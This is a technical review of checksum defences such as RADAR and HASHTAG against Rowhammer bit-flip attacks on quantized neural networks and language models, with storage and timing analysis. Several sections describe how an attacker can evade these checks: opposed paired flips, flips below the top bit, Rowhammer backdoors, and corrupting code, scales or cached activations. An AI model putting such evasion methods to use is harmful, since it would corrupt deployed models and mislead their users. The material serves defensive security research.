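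Halting is safer when a wrong answer is worse than no answer, as in a medical system where a doctor can take over. But a single detected flip can then stop the service. If stopping is dangerous, as in a moving vehicle, a second system should take over, preferably with its own memory so that the same attack cannot reach both.

A reload can fail if the program reads the file through the operating system's cache, because the cached copy is also in main memory and may contain the same flips. The program should read directly from the drive and check the result against a full hash of the file, since a two-bit signature can miss paired flips.

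Reloading also doesn't stop the attacker from flipping bits again. Yao and colleagues note that flipped bits generally do not survive a memory reset or reboot, but their attack disabled a network in only a few minutes. If alarms return after a reload, the operator should move the model to another machine or remove other users from the current one.

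## Choosing the group size: storage and running time

Small groups improve both detection and repair, but they need more storage. All the golden signatures have to fit in memory that the attacker cannot write to, and most chips have little of it.

### How much storage the signatures need

A model with W weights has W/G groups. A byte holds four two-bit signatures, so together they take

W/(4G) bytes

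A three-bit signature raises this to 3W/(8G). Padding adds at most one group per layer.

ResNet-18 has about 11.7 million weights, so groups of 512 need about 5,700 bytes of storage. ResNet-20 has only about 270,000 weights but needs about 8,400 bytes, because its groups of 8 are 64 times smaller. Li and colleagues report 5.6 KB and 8.2 KB, which match these estimates if 1 KB is 1,024 bytes, as in the rest of this section.

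### From secure memory to a group size

A defender can choose G as follows:

1. Find out how many bytes of secure memory, S, are left after setting aside space for the keys and for working totals.
2. Compute W/(4S), the smallest group size that fits, and round up to a convenient number.
3. Attack a test copy of the model, zero the flagged groups and measure the accuracy.
4. Measure the per-flip detection rate at the same group size.

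With 16 KB free, for example, ResNet-18 needs groups of at least 179 weights, so 192 is a reasonable choice. If accuracy is too low at step 3, smaller groups would help but would not fit in memory. The defender then has to find more memory, cover less of the model, or reload the weights after an alarm. If detection is too low at step 4, the defender can try smaller groups, better grouping or a third signature bit, depending on which flips the check missed.

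Li and colleagues plotted recovered accuracy against storage for several group sizes and picked the point on each curve that looked like the best trade-off. The formula gives the storage for each group size they considered.

| Network | G | Two-bit signatures | Three-bit signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 8 (chosen) | 8.2 KB | 12.3 KB |
| ResNet-20 | 16 | 4.1 KB | 6.1 KB |
| ResNet-20 | 32 | 2.0 KB | 3.1 KB |
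| ResNet-18 | 128 | 22.3 KB | 33.4 KB |
| ResNet-18 | 256 | 11.1 KB | 16.7 KB |
| ResNet-18 | 512 (chosen) | 5.6 KB | 8.4 KB |

The group size chosen for ResNet-20 is easy to defend, since groups of 32 would have saved only 6 KB and lowered accuracy after ten flips by about 20 points. The choice for ResNet-18 is more debatable. Groups of 128 would have recovered 5.6 points more but used an extra 17 KB, and they are probably the better choice for a defender who has the space.

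The group size can vary by layer. ResNet-18's first layer and its four layers of 36,864 weights hold 1.3% of the model's weights, but zeroing a group of 512 in any of these layers removes a noticeable share of that layer's weights. Using groups of 16 in those five layers and 512 elsewhere would add about 2.3 KB of storage. Li and colleagues used a single group size per network, so the benefit of mixing sizes is untested.

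### Language models

When G = 512, the signatures take up only about 0.05% of an 8-bit model's size, but secure memory doesn't grow with the model. The next table gives the storage at G = 512 and the smallest group sizes whose signatures would fit in two amounts of secure memory.

| Weights | Storage at G = 512 | Smallest G in 64 KB | Smallest G in 5 MB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 3.4 MB | 27,000 | 350 |
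| 70 billion | 34 MB | 270,000 | 3,500 |
| 1 trillion | 490 MB | 3.8 million | 50,000 |

The 5 MB column is realistic for some edge hardware. NVIDIA's Orin, a chip for robots and vehicles, has around 5–6 MB of memory that is free of bit flips, according to *SAVE* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025). That would hold the signatures of a 7-billion-weight model at G = 512, with little room for anything else. However, *SAVE* deals with accidental errors, and a defender against attackers also has to check that other programs can't read the keys in that memory.

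Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues (2025) argue in *LM-Fix* that checks designed for image networks need too much time and memory for language models. The memory objection is weak for a grouped checksum unless secure memory is very small, but the time objection is stronger, as the GPU measurements below show.

A group size that meets the storage and running time limits may still work poorly for repair. *Rotated Robustness* took G = 512 from RADAR's ResNet-18 setting and applied it to eight language models. Under progressive bit search, RADAR delayed the damage in several models, but all eight exceeded a perplexity of 100, the study's threshold for failure, within 100 bit flips.

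In a test with random flips in 0.03% of all weight bits, four unprotected models failed in 0.1% to 3.4% of runs, while the same models with RADAR failed in every run. At that rate, a group of 512 weights contains 1.2 flips on average, so RADAR zeroes a large part of the model. A group of G weights contains 8Gp flips on average, where p is the share of bits that flip. A defender who expects many accidental errors should keep this average well below one or turn off automatic zeroing.

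#### Using larger groups

With 64 KB of secure memory, a 7-billion-weight model needs groups of about 27,000 weights. Groups this large still work for detecting flips. If ten blind flips land in one matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the chance that any two share a group is about 7%. Zeroing is much harder to justify, because it would remove 27,000 weights to correct one. At this size, the program should reload the damaged layer instead.

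#### Covering only the sensitive layers

Rahaman and colleagues estimated how much damage an attack on each weight of a ResNet-18 would do. The most damaging 1% of weights were in layers that hold 24.8% of the model. Checksums covering only those layers could use groups of 128 weights and take the same storage as groups of 512 across the whole network.

In their supporting test, the network kept 95.0% accuracy with 6% of bits flipped. However, their fault model put errors only in the protected layers, so the test does not show what happens when an attacker flips bits in the unprotected layers. Partial protection also worked much less well on MobileNet-V2 than on other networks in Galil and colleagues' tests.

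*Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* used a fairer test, removing the protected weights from the attacker's options and rerunning the search. Three flips could break one type of robot-control model without protection, and protecting 3.1–5.3% of the weights raised the number needed. If protecting 5.3% were enough for a 7-billion-weight model, 64 KB of signatures would allow groups of about 1,400 weights. The same study estimates that one parity byte for every eight bytes of such a model would take 0.9 GB, about 260 times as much as two-bit signatures for the whole model at G = 512.

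#### Keeping the signatures in ordinary memory

The defender can also store the signatures in main memory and protect them with a second check, such as a message authentication code, a short tag that only someone with the secret key can compute. The key stays on the chip. If a tag doesn't match, the signatures have changed, so the program reloads them without changing the weights.

This second check covers so few bytes that it can be slow per byte without adding much running time. Guo, Liu and colleagues, who designed the ModelShield defence, report that verifying a network's weights with hashes in real time can slow inference by up to seven times. At G = 512, the signatures are 1/2,048 the size of 8-bit weights, so a hash that takes as long per byte would add only about 0.3% to inference time.

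Storing the signatures in ordinary memory may let the attacker read them. An attacker who also knows the weights could try all 65,536 values of a 16-bit masking key, with each possible interleaving distance, until the computed signatures match the stored ones. A layer with 72 groups provides 144 bits to compare, which is more than enough to identify the right key and distance. The defender should therefore encrypt the signatures or derive the mask and the grouping from a 128-bit key.

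Kummer and colleagues suggest keeping reference data in a trusted execution environment, such as Intel SGX or Arm TrustZone. TrustZone controls which software can access a region of memory, but it doesn't prevent Rowhammer from flipping bits there, so signatures in main memory would still need the second check.

### Running time on a simulated processor

Li and colleagues measured running time in gem5, a computer hardware simulator. They simulated eight Arm Cortex-M4F cores running at 1 GHz, with a 32 KB first-level cache and a 64 KB second-level cache. The networks processed one image at a time.

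| Network | No check | Check without interleaving | Check with interleaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, G = 8 | 66.3 ms | 68.7 ms (+3.56%) | 69.8 ms (+5.27%) |
| ResNet-18, G = 512 | 3.268 s | 3.287 s (+0.58%) | 3.328 s (+1.83%) |

RADAR's abstract reports an added running time of under 1%, but this is the ResNet-18 figure without interleaving, so it excludes the secret grouping. The detection rate in the same abstract does depend on interleaving, so the added time of under 2% in the paper's conclusion is the fairer figure for ResNet-18. Neither figure applies to ResNet-20.

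ResNet-20's higher percentage probably comes from its small groups, because the program has to finish and compare a signature for every group. Both networks use each weight about 150 times per image, so if the checking time depended only on the number of weights, the check would add about the same percentage to both. The two results without interleaving are consistent with a checking time of about 1.5 nanoseconds per weight plus 60 nanoseconds per group. On that estimate, ResNet-18 would have an overhead of 0.7% with groups of 128 and about 3% with groups of 8. These figures are rough guesses because they rely on two timings estimated from only two measurements.

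#### Why scattered reads take longer

Interleaving increased the time the check takes on ResNet-18 from 19 to 60 milliseconds. Li and colleagues do not explain the increase, but the cache is the likely cause. Processors fetch memory in blocks, typically of 64 bytes. A group of 512 neighboring weights fills eight blocks. If the weights are 512 places apart, each is in a different block, and the processor has to fetch 32 KB to use 512 bytes. That would fill the simulated first-level cache. The next group needs other bytes from the same blocks, which the cache may already have discarded.

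The program can avoid most of this by keeping a running total for each group and reading the weights in memory order. ResNet-18's largest layers have 4,608 groups, so 16-bit totals would take 9 KB. A language-model matrix with 58.7 million weights would need 224 KB. The program can reuse this space for the next layer, but the attacker must not be able to change the totals while they are in use.

#### Why batches reduce the overhead

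A network that processes several images together can load each weight once and use it for all of them. The check runs once per load, so larger batches reduce the checking time per image. Li and colleagues expected this but did not measure it. If the rest of the work grew in proportion to the number of images, a batch of eight would reduce ResNet-18's overhead from 1.83% to about 0.2%.

### Running time on a GPU

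*Rotated Robustness* reports measurements of RADAR on an NVIDIA H200 GPU. The tests used 8-bit weights, groups of 512 and batches of eight sequences. A language model first processes the whole prompt, here about 2,048 tokens per sequence, and then generates its answer one token at a time. The table shows the time the check added to each stage, with milliseconds calculated from the reported percentages.

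| Model | Processing the prompts | Generating one token per sequence |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | +2.2% (0.7 ms) | −1.4% (−0.1 ms) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | +3.4% (6.9 ms) | +31.9% (4.4 ms) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +4.4% (40 ms) | +123.0% (44 ms) |
| Mistral-Nemo-Base-2407 | +4.9% (75 ms) | +130.8% (72 ms) |

For the two larger models, the check takes about the same time in both stages because it reads every weight once in each. That time is spread over about 16,000 tokens in the first stage but only eight in the second. The small negative figure for OPT-125M is presumably noise.

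Generation is also a bad time to reread the weights. *Fleet* (2026) describes prompt processing as limited by computation and generation as limited by memory. For a single sequence, each new token needs only two arithmetic operations per weight (*LazyWeights*, 2026), so the GPU spends most of its time waiting for weights. *Not All Errors Are Equal* raises the same objection to checksums in language models.

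Even so, these measurements probably overstate how long a well-written check would take. An H200 can read about 4.8 TB per second, so one pass over Qwen2.5-7B's protected weights should take about 1.4 milliseconds, but the check took 44. The unprotected model also ran well below memory speed, at 36 milliseconds per token. If both ran at full memory speed, a separate checking pass would still roughly double the time spent reading weights.

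The measurements may not include any overhead from secret grouping. *Rotated Robustness* doesn't say whether the groups were interleaved, and its list of stored data includes a masking key for each layer but no interleaving distance.

A program can avoid the second read by computing the sums while the weights are on the chip for the multiplication. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes detection as adding almost no overhead when the checksum is built into the multiplication code. Those checksums detect arithmetic errors, though, and secret groups would be harder to build in because a GPU processes a matrix in separate tiles. A secret group has weights in many tiles, so the program would have to combine partial sums from all of them.

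A simpler option is to check less often. *DeepNcode* reports a time overhead of about 37% for its check, but argues that running it once every 1,000 inferences is enough because Rowhammer is much slower than inference. Checking Mistral-Nemo after every 100 tokens, or about every 5.5 seconds, would reduce its overhead from 131% to 1.3%. The model could produce corrupted output between checks, so the system should hold back the answer until the next check passes. Li and colleagues favor checking during every inference because earlier work showed that run-time attacks can evade periodic checks.

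### Cyclic redundancy checks and Hamming codes

A cyclic redundancy check (CRC) treats a block of data as a binary polynomial, divides it by a fixed polynomial and keeps the remainder. A Hamming code stores several parity bits, each covering a different subset of the data. With enough check bits, either method detects any one or two flipped bits in a group, which the two-bit signature can't guarantee.

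Both methods need 7 check bits for a group of 8 weights and 13 for a group of 512. Li and colleagues compared RADAR, with interleaving, against CRCs of these lengths in the same simulation.

| Network | RADAR: added time | RADAR: storage | CRC: added time | CRC: storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, G = 8 | 3.5 ms | 8.2 KB | 17.9 ms | 28.7 KB |
| ResNet-18, G = 512 | 0.060 s | 5.6 KB | 0.317 s | 36.4 KB |

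The CRC took about five times as long as RADAR on both networks and added 9.7% to ResNet-18's running time. Covering only the MSBs reduced its storage on ResNet-18 to 28.0 KB, because 10 check bits are then enough, but the added time was still 0.315 seconds. Since the CRC had only an eighth as many bits to process, this suggests that the implementation was not well optimized. Many larger processors have instructions for computing certain CRCs, which would narrow the gap.

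The storage comparison is sounder, but 512 is an awkward group size for a CRC. Twelve check bits cover up to 4,083 data bits, and 512 weights have 4,096, so they need a thirteenth. Groups of 510 would need only 12. An MSB-only CRC could use 9 bits instead of 10 with groups of 502 or fewer. RADAR would still need far less storage, and with the CRC's 36.4 KB it could use groups of about 79 weights.

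The comparison leaves out the main advantage of the longer codes, which is that they can repair errors. A 13-bit Hamming code can locate a single flipped bit among the 4,096 in a group, so the program could flip it back and restore the exact weight. A fourteenth bit would let the program repair single flips and also detect double flips, for about 39 KB in total. Since most flagged groups contain one flip, repair could avoid most of the nine-point accuracy loss that zeroing causes in ResNet-18 at G = 512. Li and colleagues did not test this. For a defender who cannot reload the weights but has another 34 KB of secure memory, the 14-bit code looks like a better choice than a plain two-bit signature.

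## What an attacker who knows the scheme can still do

Most of the detection rates so far are for attackers who ignore the check. An attacker who knows how it works can try to flip bits without the checksum detecting it, or leave the summed weights alone and damage something else. The second approach is more serious because it doesn't require any of the defender's secrets.

### Opposed flips in the same group

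Li and colleagues tested paired flips on ResNet-20. They took the ten flips from progressive bit search and added ten more, so that flips in opposite directions would cancel in a group's sum. Without interleaving, detection fell sharply, and accuracy after the repair was low. With interleaving, the check detected about the same share of flips as in an ordinary attack. The paper plots these results but doesn't give the numbers.

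Interleaving helps because the attacker has paired the flips for the wrong groups, so the two flips in a pair usually land in different groups and each changes a signature. But the program may then have to zero 20 groups instead of ten. With groups of 64, that zeroes up to 1,280 of ResNet-20's roughly 270,000 weights, compared with 160 for groups of 8. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that accuracy was much higher with small groups.

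The simulated attacker did not try to guess the secret interleaving distance, which has far fewer possible values than a keyed permutation. In another respect, the simulated attack was probably stronger than a real one, because the test assumed that the attacker could flip any chosen pair of bits before the next check.

Real memory makes that difficult. In *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021) needed about 400 milliseconds to attack each memory row. ResNet-20 takes about 70 milliseconds per image with the check, even on the slow processor that Li and colleagues simulated. A busy network would therefore run the check about five times between two flips in different rows, and would catch the first before the second could cancel it. An idle network runs no checks, so the program should also check the weights on a timer.

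It is also hard to flip two chosen bits in the same 4 KB memory page, where a group of 64 neighboring weights would normally sit. Tol and colleagues estimated that, in 128 MB of memory with 34 weak cells per page, the chance of finding a suitable page is close to 100% for one chosen bit but only 3% for two. Some of the newer chips they tested had about 100 weak cells per page, which would improve the attacker's odds.

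### What is left if the grouping leaks

If the attacker learns the grouping, only the mask still hinders paired flips. The table gives the chance that one opposed pair of MSB flips escapes detection in a layer of 36,864 weights with groups of 512. It assumes that the mask does not repeat and that both flips happen between the same two checks.

| What the attacker knows | Chance that the pair escapes |
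|---|---|
| Neither the grouping nor the mask | 1 in 144 |
| The grouping only | 1 in 2 |
| Both | Certain, if the attacker chooses a pair to suit the mask |

With ten pairs and a secret mask, all ten would escape detection only once in 1,024 attacks, so the program would almost certainly raise an alarm. But zeroing the flagged groups would leave about five pairs in the model, including about five of the original ten damaging flips, which is enough to more than halve ResNet-20's accuracy. A defender who suspects a leak should therefore reload the weights after an alarm instead.

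Interleaving can even help an attacker who knows the grouping. In a large layer, it spreads each group's members across different memory pages, so the attacker no longer needs two chosen flips in the same page.

The grouping could also leak through the alarms. An attacker who can tell when the program zeroes or reloads weights could flip pairs of bits until a pair causes no alarm, which would show that the two weights share a group. With a 1 in 144 chance of success per pair, this would take many failed attempts. If the defender changes the key after every alarm, the attacker learns nothing useful from the failures.

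### Flips one bit below the top

An attacker can avoid the most significant bits by flipping the next bit down instead, but this takes about three times as many flips, or around 30 in Li and colleagues' test on ResNet-20.

If an attacker makes 30 flips, each in a different group, the two-bit signature misses all of them only about once in a billion attacks, but around 15 remain in the model after the defense zeroes the groups it flags. An attacker who knew both the grouping and the mask could avoid detection by calculating each group's sum and choosing only flips that leave its signature unchanged.

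A third signature bit removes this option because it always changes after a lone flip in the second-highest bit. The attacker then has to target the third-highest bit, where each flip does less damage and the signature still detects about half of the flips.

### A hidden backdoor

RADAR focuses on the top bit because of attacks meant to ruin accuracy. Tol and colleagues instead aimed for a backdoor that makes the network misclassify any image containing a small trigger pattern but classify other images as before. They used Rowhammer on real memory to flip ten of ResNet-20's 2.2 million bits. The network then put 92.67% of triggered images in the attacker's chosen category. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 91.78% to 89.04%, a drop that an operator monitoring accuracy could easily overlook.

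Tol and colleagues argue that their search could avoid MSBs and so bypass RADAR. They did not run this version of the attack, and no later test seems to have settled the question. The tests of RADAR in *Rotated Robustness* and by Kummer and colleagues used standard attacks, which were not designed to avoid the check.

Tol and colleagues' tests of other defences suggest how such a restriction might affect the attack. One defence trains the weights to form two clusters. The backdoor worked on only 43% of triggered images against this defence when accuracy on ordinary images stayed near 90%. Another defence, weight reconstruction, spreads the effect of a flip over other weights. The backdoor succeeded 33% of the time when the attacker ignored this defence and 94% when the attacker's search took it into account. A restriction can therefore weaken a backdoor badly, but it may fail if the attacker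 plans for it.

If the backdoor did work without MSB flips, RADAR would probably detect it but would be unlikely to remove it. Suppose the ten flips fall in separate groups and are spread evenly over the seven lower bits. The two-bit signature would detect each flip about 14% of the time and at least one of the ten about 78% of the time. A three-bit signature would raise the chance of an alarm to about 96%. Larger networks needed more flips, such as 99 for a ResNet-18 on the same images, which would almost certainly trigger an alarm. But most of the flips would survive zeroing, which is another reason to reload the weights instead.

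#### The cost of covering every bit

Tol and colleagues estimate that protecting all eight bits would add 40.11% to ResNet-20's running time. The figure appears to be eight times RADAR's added time of 3.5 milliseconds, divided by its total time of 69.8 milliseconds. This calculation would make sense if each bit position needed its own pass over the weights.

The program already adds up whole weights and then discards most of the result, so a sum doesn't need separate passes. Keeping the lowest nine bits of the total would detect any single flip in any position with no further additions. It would mostly require extra storage. ResNet-20's signatures would grow from 8.2 KB to about 37 KB with groups of 8, and ResNet-18's from 5.6 KB to about 25 KB with groups of 512. Two opposite flips in the same bit position could still cancel, so the grouping and the mask would have to stay secret.

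### Attacks on the signatures

*DeepNcode* criticizes RADAR for needing secure on-chip memory and for assuming that the attacker leaves the golden signatures alone. It says an attacker who can reach a signature can break the scheme "with one additional fault".

An attacker can also alter signatures kept in ordinary memory, but one extra fault is rarely enough to hide an attack. An MSB flip always changes the signature bit S_B, and half the time it changes the other signature bit too. To hide ten MSB flips in ten groups, the attacker would therefore need about 15 more flips, all in exact positions. Causing a false alarm takes much less precision, since flipping one signature bit can make the program zero a healthy group.

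On-chip storage rules out both attacks, and an authentication tag exposes them where the signatures have to stay in ordinary memory.

### Attacks on the program

Even perfect signatures are useless if the attacker can stop the program from comparing them. Li and colleagues assume that the system kernel is safe, but the checking program is ordinary code, and on servers and phones it usually runs from the same kind of memory as the weights.

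Compilers can turn a neural network into a standalone program that contains both its weights and its code. *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on such programs in real DDR4 memory. An average of 1.4 bit flips in the code reduced a network to random guessing, compared with 12 to 24 in earlier attacks on weights. Quantized networks were almost as easy to break. The attacker needed to know only the network's structure. Since the attack did not change the weights, a weight checksum would not have detected it.

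An attacker can also disable the check itself by flipping a bit in the program's code. *BITSHIELD* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one flip makes a function return early and skip any later comparison. The paper does not report an attack on a working copy of RADAR.

Their remedy adds two checks. In the first, the program computes a checksum of its own code before each layer and halts if the result has changed. The second computes a gradient backwards from the network's output and compares the gradient's size with the range seen on training data.

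An attacker could skip the code comparison with another bit flip, so Chen, Yuan and colleagues tie the gradient check to the code. The compiler scrambles some of the numbers in that check using the correct code checksum, and the running program unscrambles them using the checksum it has just computed. If the code has changed, the numbers come out wrong and the gradient is likely to fall outside its normal range.

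None of 5,000 simulated attacks on the code succeeded, and the defence increased running time by 2.47% on average. In 47% of the attacks, the attacker found no usable bit to flip, so the checks had nothing to detect at run time. The tests also left out quantized networks, the kind RADAR protects.

BITSHIELD is weaker against changes to the weights. About 7.5% of those attacks succeeded, or about 15% when the attacker avoided up to 90% of the bits that most affect the gradient check. It would work better alongside a weight checksum than as a replacement for one.

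RADAR could derive its masking key from both the secret seed and a fresh checksum of the code. A change to the code would then make about three-quarters of the signatures wrong, which should make the program stop. A separate monitor could detect a missing report after each pass, in case a bit flip makes the program skip the whole check. Neither addition seems to have been tried.

A simpler solution is to run the program from flash memory, which suits small embedded devices better than servers. *DeepNcode* relies on flash for its own decoding routine, arguing that it is safe from Rowhammer and most other fault attacks.

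### Parts of the model outside the sum

#### Biases and normalization weights

The easiest way around RADAR is probably to attack the high-precision tensors it doesn't check. Abumandour and colleagues showed that random bit flips there can do severe damage even when the attacker knows none of the model's values. A single flip in one of ResNet-18's high-precision tensors changed a median of 54% of the network's intermediate values by more than a tenth, compared with 1% for a flip in an 8-bit weight.

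Two other defences did little to stop the attack. Limiting intermediate values to a normal range left its success rate unchanged on all six image and speech networks, because 8-bit inference already imposes nearly the same limits. Aegis, which takes the network's output from a randomly chosen layer, raised the median number of bit flips needed to break ResNet-18 only from four to six.

*SBFA* found a similar weakness in language models. Its attack looks for a single bit flip that reduces accuracy below random guessing. It found one in 11 of 14 combinations of model and test when it could change only 8-bit weights, and in all 14 when it could also change the unquantized biases and normalization weights.

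The same study suggests that range tests alone are not enough to protect floating-point models. It allowed only flips that kept the weight within its layer's normal range, which rules out the huge values produced by flipping the top exponent bit. One flip was still enough in all 14 tests of 16-bit models.

#### Scale factors

Flipping a bit in a scale factor changes the effective value of every weight that shares it. Those weights may make up a whole layer, a channel or a small block. The stored integers stay the same, so their checksums do too. *Rotated Robustness* cites a 2025 attack on vision transformers that changes their scale factors.

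*Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (2026) measured how many weights a single bit flip affects in one matrix of Llama-3-8B. A flip changed one weight in the unquantized matrix and 70 in a version compressed with AWQ, a common quantization method. In a simulation of a newer format that generates weights from short stored seeds, a flip affected 16.77 million weights, almost the entire matrix.

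Protected copies are practical for biases but not always for scales. A 7-billion-weight model with one 16-bit scale for every 128 weights has about 55 million scales, which take 109 MB. The program can instead group the scales and compute signatures, as it does for floating-point weights. Scales are normally positive and small, so the program can also check that their sign bit and top exponent bit are both 0.

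#### Cached activations

Activations are the intermediate values a network computes from its input. Chen, Yuan and colleagues consider them poor targets because each new input overwrites them. That is true of image classifiers, but language-model servers often keep some of these values for reuse. For example, when many requests begin with the same instructions, the server processes that text once and stores the results in a key-value cache.

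Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, flipped single bits in such a cache while Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-weight language model, was using it. The next table shows how flipping the highest fraction bit of a 16-bit value affected questions that the model had answered correctly before the flip. Flipping the sign bit had much the same effect.

| Task | Responses that changed | Responses that became wrong |
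|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ (programming) | 13% | 0.29% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.53% | 0.31% |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 64% | 3.8% |

The damage per request is small, and some of it would occur without an attack. Changing only how the MMLU-Pro questions were batched made 1.5% of the answers wrong. But a corrupted block affects every request that uses it, and the wrong answers mostly looked like ordinary mistakes. In one test, the model was instructed to refuse medical questions. For 11 of 30 flips, it refused at least one request and then made a medical claim anyway.

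A checksum on the weights cannot detect any of this. Yamamoto and Matsuura recommend computing a checksum when the server stores each block and verifying it before each use. In their earlier work, this check detected all 120 injected flips with no false alarms and almost no loss of speed. They injected all the flips in software and note that nobody has yet used Rowhammer to flip bits in a long-lived shared block. The maintainers of vLLM, the serving software they tested, declined their security report, considering the threat implausible in current deployments.

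### Flips between the check and the use

An attacker can also change a weight after the program has checked it. RADAR is meant to check weights as they arrive in on-chip memory and then use those copies, which Rowhammer can't reach. This is difficult with interleaved groups because each group's weights are spread over the whole layer. ResNet-18's largest layers are far bigger than the caches in Li and colleagues' simulation. A program that finishes checking such a layer before starting to use it would have to read most of the weights from main memory again, and an attacker could change them in between.

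The next pass will normally detect such a flip. According to Tol and colleagues, a weak memory cell can flip in only one direction, so the attacker can't simply flip the bit back to avoid detection. Detection limits the damage to one inference or one batch, but that may be enough for an attacker who needs only one wrong answer.

The program can close this gap by reading each weight once, using that value for both the checksum and the multiplication, and holding back the layer's output until the signatures match. If it has to rerun the layer after a repair, it should run the check again during the rerun.

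### Which changes help against which attacks

| Attacker's goal | Bits used | What the two-bit check detects | Change that helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruin accuracy without knowing the grouping | Opposed pairs of MSBs | Nearly all flips, unless the layer is small | Keyed grouping, with smaller groups in small layers |
| Ruin accuracy after learning the grouping | Opposed pairs of MSBs | About half the pairs, or none if the mask leaks too | New keys, frequent checks, and reloading after an alarm |
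| Ruin accuracy without using MSBs | The next bit down | About half the flips | A third signature bit |
| Plant a backdoor | Any bits below the MSB | Few flips, but often enough for an alarm | Nine-bit signatures and reloading |
| Ruin accuracy without changing 8-bit weights | Biases, normalization weights or scale factors | Nothing | Separate checksums or protected copies |
| Hide damage or cause false alarms | Golden signatures | Misses damaged groups or flags healthy ones | On-chip storage or an authentication tag |
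| Disable the check or the network | Program code | Nothing | Code in flash memory, or a BITSHIELD-style code check |
| Corrupt answers to many users | Cached activations | Nothing | A checksum on each cached block |
| Corrupt a single answer | Weights that have already passed the check | Nothing until the next pass | One read for both the sum and the multiplication |

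## When another integrity check is the better choice

A grouped checksum narrows the damage down to a few hundred weights, which is useful only if the program uses that location. A program that reloads the whole model after every alarm only needs to detect that some weight has changed. Zeroing the flagged group also cannot restore the original weights, which a device that cannot reload the model may need.

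### When an alarm is enough

#### One hash per layer

HASHTAG, the defence by Javaheripi and Koushanfar, stores a one-byte hash for each protected layer. It uses the Pearson hash, which updates a single byte once per weight with the help of a table T that lists the numbers from 0 to 255 in random order. In Python:

```
def pearson(weights, order, T):
    h = 0
    for i in order:
        h = T[h ^ (int(weights[i]) & 255)]
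    return h
```

The program reads the weights in a secret order. A change to one weight always changes the result. The changed weight leads to a different entry in the table T, and no two entries are equal, so the running value h is different after that step. It stays different at every later step because the remaining weights are unchanged.

Changing a second weight can return the hash h to its original value, but only for one of that weight's 256 possible values. Several changes in one layer therefore escape detection with a probability of about 1/256. Javaheripi and Koushanfar tested this by changing 2 to 16 values in a list of 1,000, and the hash missed about 0.4% of the changes.

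The hash protects all eight bits of a weight equally, so it is as certain to detect a single flip in the lowest bit as one in the MSB. But a one-byte signature is short for a whole layer. The next table gives the chance of missing an attack on a layer of 36,864 weights. The 32-bit hash combines four Pearson hashes that use different lookup tables.

| Flips in the layer | 8-bit hash | 32-bit hash | RADAR, G = 512 |
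|---|---|---|---|
| One, in the MSB | Never | Never | Never |
| One, in the next bit down | Never | Never | About 1 in 2 |
| Two MSBs | 1 in 256 | 1 in 4.3 billion | 1 in 144 |
| Three MSBs | 1 in 256 | 1 in 4.3 billion | Never |
| Ten MSBs | 1 in 256 | 1 in 4.3 billion | 1 in 69 million |

RADAR is much better than the one-byte hash at detecting long attacks on the MSBs, because it keeps 144 signature bits for this layer. A hash with four bytes per layer detects these attacks better than RADAR, but it takes four times as long to compute as the one-byte hash.

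#### HASHTAG's comparison with RADAR

Javaheripi and Koushanfar report 100% detection for HASHTAG, compared with 97.5% for RADAR on ResNet-20 and 96.2% on ResNet-18. HASHTAG used 2.1 KB of storage on ResNet-20, compared with 8.2 KB for RADAR, and 1.8 KB on ResNet-18, compared with 5.6 KB. Javaheripi and Koushanfar took RADAR's figures from its paper instead of running it themselves.

The 100% figure is partly a result of the setup. Javaheripi and Koushanfar chose the number of hashed layers, 8 for ResNet-20 and 7 for ResNet-18, so that every flip in their attacks landed in one of them. They counted a flip as detected if its layer's hash changed. In ResNet-18, this narrows the damage to a layer of up to 2.4 million weights, while RADAR narrows it to 512 weights. Setting a whole layer to zero would destroy the network, so HASHTAG reloads the model after an alarm.

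HASHTAG's storage advantage could be larger if all the layers shared a lookup table. It stores a one-byte hash and a 256-byte table for each layer. With one shared table, the 21 layers of ResNet-18 would need 277 bytes in total.

Covering every layer is also safer than covering a few. HASHTAG picks layers by estimating how much a sign change in each would increase the network's error, and hashing two layers was enough to detect all 50 attacks on ResNet-18. But those attacks weren't designed to evade the defence, and an attacker who knows which layers are hashed can target the others. Even ordinary attacks vary a lot in which layers they hit. *NeuroPots* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2023) attacked ResNet-20 three times with different input data, and no layer was hit all three times.

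HASHTAG's speed advantage over RADAR is smaller than the factor of 175 to 183 that Javaheripi and Koushanfar report. They compare the time each check takes as a percentage of inference time, but the inference times are very different. ResNet-18 took 20.9 seconds per inference on their ARM processor and 3.27 seconds in RADAR's simulation. HASHTAG's check took about 2 milliseconds on ResNet-18 and RADAR's took 60, a factor of about 30. For ResNet-20, the factor is about 18. Even these factors probably overstate HASHTAG's advantage, because it ran on a different processor and checked only some of the layers.

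Pearson hashing is less suitable for GPUs. Each step uses the previous step's result, so the GPU cannot divide one hash among its cores. A defender would have to split a large matrix into blocks and hash them separately.

#### A cryptographic hash of the whole model

A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 needs no secret order, because no one knows how to find two inputs with the same 256-bit result. The defender only has to keep the 32-byte reference value where the attacker cannot change it.

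In *BridgeHammer*, Wang, Roy and Fei (2026) used Rowhammer to plant backdoors in networks running on an Intel processor's built-in GPU, which shares main memory with the processor. As a countermeasure, their program hashes all the weights once, after loading them and just before the first inference, and stops if the hash is wrong. They measured how long this hashing takes.

| Network (8-bit) | Weights | SHA-256 time |
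|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 262 KiB | 2.42 ms |
| VGG-16 | 14.3 MiB | 111 ms |
| ResNet-50 | 24.3 MiB | 206 ms |

At about 120 MiB per second, checking a model with 7 billion 8-bit weights would take nearly a minute, which may be acceptable at startup but not during every inference. Processors with built-in SHA instructions would be several times faster.

A full hash computed at startup cannot detect later bit flips, so a long-running service would have to repeat it. It also works well with a grouped checksum, where the hash verifies the model when the program loads it and the checksum checks for changes after that.

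#### Weight encoding

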